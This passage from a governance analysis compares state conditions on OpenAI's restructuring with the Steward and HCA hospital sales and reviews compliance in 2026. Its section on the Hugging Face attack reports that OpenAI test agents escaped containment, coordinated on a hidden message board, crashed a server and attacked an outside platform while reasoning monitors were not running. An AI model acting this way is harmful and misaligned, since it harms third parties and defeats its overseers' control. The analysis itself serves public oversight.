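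- The Foundation could sell its ordinary shares. A sale of most of them might trigger California's general notice rule, if that rule applies to Delaware charities.

The attorney general could still challenge any of these as a breach of the directors' duties, provided he learned of it in time.

### Caritas Christi and Steward

Two hospital sales show what can happen to conditions over a longer period. Caritas Christi was a Catholic nonprofit with six hospitals in eastern Massachusetts and badly underfunded pensions. In 2010 it agreed to sell them to Steward, an affiliate of the investment firm Cerberus. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010) supported the sale because Caritas could not practicably continue as a charity. Steward accepted these conditions, among others:

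- It had to spend or commit $400 million on the health system within four years, or donate the shortfall to a charitable foundation that the attorney general would choose.
- It could not close a hospital for three years. For another two, it could close one only if the hospital had lost money two years running, and only after an 18-month review and six months' notice.
- It could not go public, sell the system or a hospital, or borrow to pay dividends for three years.
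- It paid $1.5 million for five years of monitoring by the attorney general and the state's health department.

These terms were far easier to measure than most of OpenAI's. A draft enforcement agreement attached to the statement also let the attorney general, Martha Coakley, enforce them directly against Steward, with its affiliates as guarantors. She could seek a court order without posting a bond, and any amendment to the terms she enforced required her consent. The MOU has no comparable section on remedies.

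The conditions did not last long, however. Members of the public had asked for up to ten years of protection against closures and seven against a sale. Coakley, the Massachusetts attorney general, answered that longer promises would have made Steward cut its other commitments, and that keeping one or two weak hospitals open could endanger all six. She also saw no evidence that earlier changes of hospital ownership in the state had disrupted care. Her office monitored the company and in January 2013 published its *Interim Reports on Steward Health Care System*, one on compliance and one on the wider effects of Steward's purchases.

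The monitoring period and the last limits on closures ended in 2015. In 2016 Steward raised about $1.2 billion by selling and mortgaging hospital property to a real estate company, Medical Properties Trust. Steward's hospitals then owed rent on buildings they had previously owned. Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. Carney Hospital, one of the original six, closed that August. Norwood had been closed since a flood in 2020, and the other four passed to nonprofit operators.

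A seven-year limit on selling a hospital's assets would have run until late 2017. It might have given the state a say over the 2016 deal, depending on whether land and buildings counted as substantially all of a hospital's assets. Longer limits might still not have saved Carney, because a company that can't pay its bills is unlikely to keep a promise to stay open. But Coakley's monitoring ended before the company took on the obligations that later strained its finances. OpenAI's conditions have no fixed end date, which avoids that mistake.

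### Mission Health and HCA

North Carolina obtained longer promises and an independent monitor but still ended up in court over what the promises meant. The for-profit hospital company HCA bought Mission Health, a nonprofit system based in Asheville, for $1.5 billion in 2019. The proceeds funded a new charity, Dogwood Health Trust, which uses an outside firm to check HCA's compliance, according to Carolina Public Press.

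HCA promised that for ten years it "shall not discontinue the provision of" listed services at the main hospital, according to the North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026). Before letting the sale proceed, Josh Stein, then the state's attorney general, had a similar promise for the smaller local hospitals extended from five years to ten and their list of services made more specific, as the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Key terms before and after Attorney General's Office negotiations* shows. He did not change the wording for the main hospital.

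In 2023, North Carolina Attorney General Josh Stein and Dogwood notified HCA of two potential breaches, according to the state Department of Justice's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Stein's Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023). Stein sued HCA on 14 December and asked the court to restore emergency and cancer care to their pre-sale levels. On 27 July 2026, Judge Julianna Earp ruled on the issues she could decide without a trial.

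| Words in the agreement | HCA's reading | The attorney general's reading | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shall not discontinue" | Do not end a service entirely | Keep it at least at its level before the sale | Ambiguous; left for trial |
| "provision" | Supply the space, staff and equipment for doctors who choose to use them | Do whatever is needed to provide the service | The attorney general's reading |
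| "Oncology services" | Leaves out complex treatment of blood cancers | Includes it | Ambiguous; left for trial |
| Trauma care "generally consistent" with the existing programme | Allows some lapses | Not possible with so few staff | Unclear; left for trial |

Cancer doctors employed by the hospital saw 128 new patients in December 2022 and 10 in December 2023. That drop is strong evidence of a breach under the attorney general's reading of the first row, but under HCA's reading, the ten patients could show that the service continued.

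The clause on trauma care relied on an outside standard, which allows at most two intensive care patients per nurse. Mission's chief nurse testified that the hospital exceeded this limit fewer than four times a month. The judge could not say whether that was "generally consistent" with the standard, so the word "generally" removed much of the benefit of having a numerical limit.

HCA won outright on one claim, that the hospital had not always offered ear, nose and throat surgery. The attorney general had identified no evidence of it. If the agreement had required HCA to keep and hand over a daily record of which surgeons were available, the question would have been easy to answer.

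People involved in the sale had foreseen the main ambiguity. Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, wanted a general description of services, but HCA insisted on a literal list. He gave way, writing to HCA that "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal". During the state's review, a lawyer in Stein's office wrote to colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to keep services at current levels, and added, "That's not what the APA [the purchase agreement] says". HCA now argues that the lawyer's reading should prevent the attorney general from claiming the opposite. The North Carolina Business Court would not accept that argument before trial, partly because the record does not clearly show that anyone had told HCA about the lawyer's reading. The state could have avoided much of the dispute by insisting on clearer wording in 2018.

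No trial date had been set when McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA* reported the ruling, and the ten-year promise runs only until early 2029. Federal inspectors have found patients at Mission to be in "immediate jeopardy" four times in five years, most recently in January 2026, according to Stein's successor, Jeff Jackson, quoted in Carolina Journal's *Retiring judge allows Jackson's Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed*. A separate antitrust settlement extended one of HCA's promises, requiring it to keep Transylvania Regional Hospital open until at least 2032, Healthcare Dive reported.

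Dogwood can be critical more easily than the OpenAI Foundation can. It received cash from the sale, whereas most of the Foundation's wealth and most of its directors are tied to the company it oversees. Even so, it was the attorney general who sued. He may act only if Dogwood fails to take appropriate action within forty days of his notice, and he and HCA now dispute whether he gave that notice properly. Having a backup enforcer was valuable, but the notice requirement gave HCA another defence.

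The MOU promises that the SSC's approval right will match "current practice", a phrase much like "generally consistent". If OpenAI and the state disagree about that right, a judge will first have to determine what the practice was in 2025.

### Drafting a condition that lasts

Vague wording sometimes has good reasons. Paulus thought it impossible to list everything a hospital does, and nobody in 2025 could list every danger that a future AI model might pose. A company may also refuse to sign anything more precise. But the Mission case shows that a vague promise moves the disagreement to a time when the company already owns the business. Someone drafting a condition could work through these points:

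1. Describe the required act. If the condition preserves an existing practice, attach a written record of that practice.
2. Try the key words on a borderline case before signing, and settle any disagreement then.
3. Make the company keep the records that would reveal a breach, and hand them over.
4. Leave the judgement to someone who gains nothing from a lenient answer.
5. Have the company that must perform the duty sign the agreement, and bind its successors.
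6. Include a consequence that needs no lawsuit, such as Steward's duty to donate any shortfall in its spending.
7. Charge the cost of monitoring to the company, not the charity.
8. Let the condition end only when a court or regulator finds, after public notice, that the public no longer needs it.

The MOU's clause on public reports fails most of these tests. It requires the PBC to publish reports "at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". A stronger version might read:

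> By 31 January each year, the PBC shall publish a report on the previous calendar year. For each model that it released or used internally, the report shall list the safety tests completed beforehand and every delay, halt or other measure that the SSC required, with reasons. It shall also state how many full-time staff worked for the SSC. The SSC chair shall certify the report or explain in it why not. The PBC may leave out details that would help an attacker, but shall give them to the Attorney General. If the report is more than 30 days late or incomplete, the Attorney General may appoint an examiner to finish it at the PBC's expense. This duty binds the PBC and its successors, whether or not the Foundation holds Class N stock, until the San Francisco Superior Court ends it after public notice.

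The PBC would have to sign this itself. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a separate model, because a lab makes many versions of each model and could otherwise report on only a few.

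## How OpenAI's commitments were kept and enforced in the first year

By December 2026, OpenAI had kept most of the commitments that outsiders can check. The commitments that matter most for safety are much harder to judge, because compliance depends on what directors considered and what management told them. The table compares the main terms with the public record since October 2025. Much of the evidence comes from a review that Not For Private Gain published in September 2026. "Cannot be told" means the answer depends on facts that neither OpenAI nor the states have made public.

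| Commitment | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors | Met | It still holds the Class N stock |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Met | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The PBC shares the nonprofit's mission and publishes the Charter | Met | No public change to either since closing |
| Both headquarters stay in California | Met | OpenAI remains in San Francisco |
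| OpenAI takes measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Met | It has added protections, though critics call them inadequate |
| The SSC can delay or halt releases | Met | Its chair testified to two formal requests for a delay |
| The SSC has a contractual right of approval | Cannot be told | The contract is unpublished |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Cannot be told | The rule is in the PBC's certificate, but outsiders don't know how directors apply it |
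| The PBC supplies the staff and resources the Foundation needs | Cannot be told | The agreement is unpublished, and the SSC has no publicly known staff |
| Most PBC directors are independent | Cannot be told | OpenAI counts eight of nine, but the board's standard is unpublished |
| Three PBC committees have only independent directors | Cannot be told | OpenAI has not said who sits on them |
| OpenAI gives California timely information | Cannot be told | California alleges that OpenAI withheld details of incidents |
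| The PBC reports publicly on its mission every year | Not met | No report appears to be public 13 months after closing |

Not For Private Gain marked eight terms "presumed compliant", generally because nothing public pointed to a breach. That presumption is fair for a change of control, which would be hard to hide, but weaker for the annual training of dual directors, because the public record would look the same whether or not the training happened.

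*OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but argues that it missed their intent. It calls Christiano's appointment last-minute, which is a little harsh, since he joined on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline. Its criticism of the appointment's effect is better supported, because nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards.

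### The missing report and the shorter mission

The PBC does not appear to have published its first report on progress toward its mission by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Safety* news listing includes a community safety report of 30 October among its posts from early October to 9 November, but no mission report. If the year runs from closing, the PBC missed a 28 October deadline. OpenAI could argue that the MOU sets no date and that "annually" gives it until the end of the calendar year. That reading is possible but less natural, and it would give OpenAI only a few more weeks.

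Delaware's statute requires public benefit corporations only to give their stockholders a statement every two years, although the Fletcher School at Tufts University describes an annual public report as a duty of all such corporations. The public's claim to a yearly report from OpenAI therefore comes mainly from the conditions that the two states negotiated.

Another complaint is that OpenAI's stated mission no longer mentions safety. OpenAI has described its mission in nine annual tax returns and changed the wording six times, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) compared the returns in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that OpenAI removed the reference to safety in the 2024 return. That return replaced several sentences with one, which says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Fortune dates the change to the 2025 form, probably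 because OpenAI filed the 2024 return in 2025.

The change does not breach the MOU, which ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax returns. The return also covers a year that ended ten months before the recapitalization. OpenAI has explained that it planned to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", which makes safety part of the method. A director would struggle to argue that dangerous AGI benefits everyone, so the legal effect is probably small. But someone reading only the tax return would no longer learn that the charity had committed to safety.

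### What the Safety and Security Committee did

The best evidence that the SSC has used its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back.

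Kolter testified under oath, so his account is good evidence that the SSC does more than receive presentations. But the public does not know which models he meant, when the delays happened or how long they lasted. The SSC has had its present powers since September 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the attorneys general made those powers a condition. A request that the company did not resist also does not show what would happen if it wanted to refuse.

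The committee also appears to have very little staff support. At the time of the 2025 deal, it had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff, according to 80,000 Hours. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, but Not For Private Gain found in September that they worked on grants and general operations. It found no public sign of anyone employed to oversee the PBC, and the Foundation had no chief executive.

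Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a possible reason at the trial when he described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The SSC could borrow the PBC's experts, but it would then depend on the people whose work it is supposed to check. The Foundation could afford its own specialists. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, and ten full-time specialists at $500,000 each would cost half of one percent of that.

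The *Report Card* treats the lack of staff as a failure to meet the MOU's requirements, but the clause requires only the support that the Foundation's own board decides it needs. If the directors never ask for staff, the PBC has not refused to provide them. Critics would then have to argue that the directors neglected their duty of care, which is harder to prove.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test of governance

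In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, and the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, shows how much some of OpenAI's staff knew beforehand:

- **May.** A team noticed that agents from separate test environments were communicating on an improvised message board. The team did not understand the significance.
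- **27 June.** Staff responding to suspicious agent activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
- **4 July.** Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly. Only then did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible, about a week after the fact.
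- **21 July.** OpenAI announced what had happened.

OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning had not run on these evaluations.

The decisions of 27 June and 7 July were clearly about safety and security. The mission-only rule may still not have applied to them, because it governs what directors may consider, and the known decisions were made below board level. The rule has little effect if staff settle such questions before any director hears of them.

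Nobody has said publicly whether the SSC knew about the earlier escapes. If management never told the committee, it could not use its right to call a halt when that was needed, and its rights to information need strengthening. If the committee knew and let testing resume, the problem was its judgement or the quality of the information it received. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the dates and subjects of the committee's briefings. So far it has said only that the SSC would oversee the investigation into the attack.

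On 18 August OpenAI announced new safeguards, paused many training and evaluation jobs until they met a higher security standard, and promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Not For Private Gain objected that the framework, last updated in April 2025, was supposed to set out safeguards for such a model before one existed, but OpenAI was working them out under pressure.

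OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a further pause from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside organisations that would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. These may well be the most useful changes of the year, but they are weak evidence about nonprofit control because management could have adopted all of them without the SSC.

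The *Report Card* also criticises OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring. By the critics' own account, the closures took roughly two years, so some came before it. OpenAI did dissolve one of the four, the Preparedness team, within the year, shortly before the attack.

### What officials did in 2026

State officials were already pursuing OpenAI on other grounds before July. The first four entries below came from officials who had no part in the restructuring agreements.

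| Date | Who acted | What they did | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | Sued over the safety and marketing of ChatGPT | Florida's consumer protection act and common law |
| June | A group of states | Demanded documents | Powers of investigation; no claims filed |
| 3 August | 15 states | Wrote to Altman about Hugging Face | None needed for a letter |
| 14 October | Federal Trade Commission | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Federal consumer protection law |
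| 30 September | California | Served an investigative subpoena | Powers of investigation |
| By 2 November | Delaware | Served an investigative subpoena | Powers of investigation |
| 16 November | California | Sued the Foundation and the PBC | Unfair competition and public nuisance |

Florida's attorney general filed a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT, including risks to children, and also named the Foundation as a defendant (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Later that month, a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents about its activities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). Both steps came before the attack, so neither could have been a response to it.

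In an August letter, 15 state attorneys general (2026), including those of Iowa, Texas and Pennsylvania, wrote of OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products". In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office presented the letter as a demand for transparency.

California was much better placed to act, because Bonta had signed the MOU. He opened an investigation in September. He said his office had been involved "since the start" and was watching whether AI companies complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that did not include charity law, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report. On 30 September he subpoenaed OpenAI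 for more details about the security of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

Delaware issued the subpoena a year after it cleared the restructuring, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). The subpoena could lead to a claim under the conditions Delaware set, but it only gathers evidence and does not commit the state to a legal theory.

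California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told his investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

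OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

He has a point about other labs, since models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. But Not For Private Gain notes that those cases began with test environments that an outside vendor had misconfigured, whereas OpenAI's models found and exploited unknown flaws in OpenAI's own containment. The gap between 80 and 27 is also specific to OpenAI. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the company could show this by describing them.

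### Why the suit relies on consumer law

Bonta framed his first big case against OpenAI since the restructuring without relying on the MOU he had negotiated to control the company. The complaint's caption lists California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision of the Civil Code, but not the MOU or the law on charitable trusts. The introduction does not mention the MOU either.

The Unfair Competition Law has practical advantages over the MOU. It applies directly to the PBC, which developed the models but never signed the MOU. It allows penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, along with restitution and the surrender of profits, while the MOU has no penalties. A claim under the law is also easier to prove. Bonta has to show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or misleading, and can point to its public assurances about monitoring. Under the MOU, he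 would first have to argue about undefined terms.

In the case over information, OpenAI might have breached the MOU if it stonewalled the attorney general's investigators, because the MOU requires it to give his office "timely information about its operations". But that clause only supports a programme of regular meetings, whereas investigators can ask a court to enforce a subpoena.

California's newer frontier AI law, SB 53, also sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation for developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI published a framework for this purpose in May 2026, but it largely covers models the company has released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models, which would make a claim under SB 53 harder.

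California Attorney General Rob Bonta did not give up any rights by suing under consumer law. He reserved all rights in the MOU, which also provides that its terms do not determine either side's rights in other litigation. Disputes under the MOU belong in the same court as the consumer suit, so he could try to add a claim under the MOU later if the evidence supports one.

Still, the choice suggests that the MOU is more useful for describing how OpenAI should govern itself than for enforcement when something goes wrong. The two kinds of law also protect different things, so a judge who finds a public nuisance can order OpenAI to contain its models but has no obvious reason to ask whether the SSC has staff or whether dual directors put the mission first. A settlement could cover both containment and governance, and Bonta would have more bargaining power than he had in 2025, when he could only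 threaten to object.

The Foundation is an awkward defendant because the attorney general, who is supposed to protect its assets for the public, is asking a court to make it pay. The penalties might be trivial. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation. If a judge instead counted a million misled customers, each would owe $2.5 billion, and the Foundation's share would come out of money for grants. It makes sense to include the Foundation in the court orders, since it controls the PBC's board and the SSC, but the public would be better served if the PBC paid any money.

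The complaint's introduction refers to the two defendants together as "OpenAI" and does not separate what the charity's directors did from what the company did. Bonta may learn more through the exchange of evidence before trial. The SSC's minutes from May to July would probably be the most valuable documents in the case for judging whether nonprofit control works.

### What a stock market listing could change

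OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain. Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's control, which depends on its Class N stock.

Investors or their bankers might ask for weaker Class N rights as a condition of a successful offering. The Foundation could refuse, and California would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed to a material cut in those rights. The PBC could avoid the Foundation's veto over new voting shares by selling shares with no vote on directors to the public, as some founder-controlled companies do. This would leave the Foundation in a stronger position.

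Whether to sell its ordinary shares is a harder choice for the Foundation. A listing would let it sell them gradually and spend the money, which it can hardly do now. But holding them makes it harder for the other shareholders to remove PBC directors. Selling down to 10 percent would raise about $154 billion at the November 2026 valuation. The Foundation would keep control, but removing directors would take 74 percent of the other shares instead of about 86 percent.

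A public listing would affect the SSC most. At present, a decision to delay a model has no immediate financial cost. If OpenAI were listed at $1.25 trillion and its shares fell by 5 percent on news of a delay, investors would lose $62.5 billion in a day, including about $14 billion lost by the Foundation. The mission-only rule gives directors a strong defence if shareholders sue over a safety decision, so shareholders would have a reason to argue that a costly delay was really a commercial decision. The meaning of "safety and security", which is undefined, would then be disputed much more.

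A listing would also bring more disclosure, because companies that sell shares to the public must describe their risks, conflicts of interest and control arrangements in a prospectus. Cerebras's prospectus, for example, revealed many of the terms of its contract with OpenAI. The public might learn more about the SSC's approval right from OpenAI's prospectus than it has from the MOU. Ten state attorneys general have already asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of such offerings, to examine Altman's business dealings before a listing, according to the *Report Card*.

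Critics want Bonta to act before any listing. In a May 2026 letter publicised by the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to check whether its governance and its adherence to the MOU protect against conflicts. Acting early is sensible even if one doubts that the Foundation was underpaid. Before a listing, a correction would mostly take value from large investors who knew about the dispute. Afterwards, it would also take value from members of the public who had bought shares at a price based on the existing division of ownership, and a judge would be much more reluctant to change that division.
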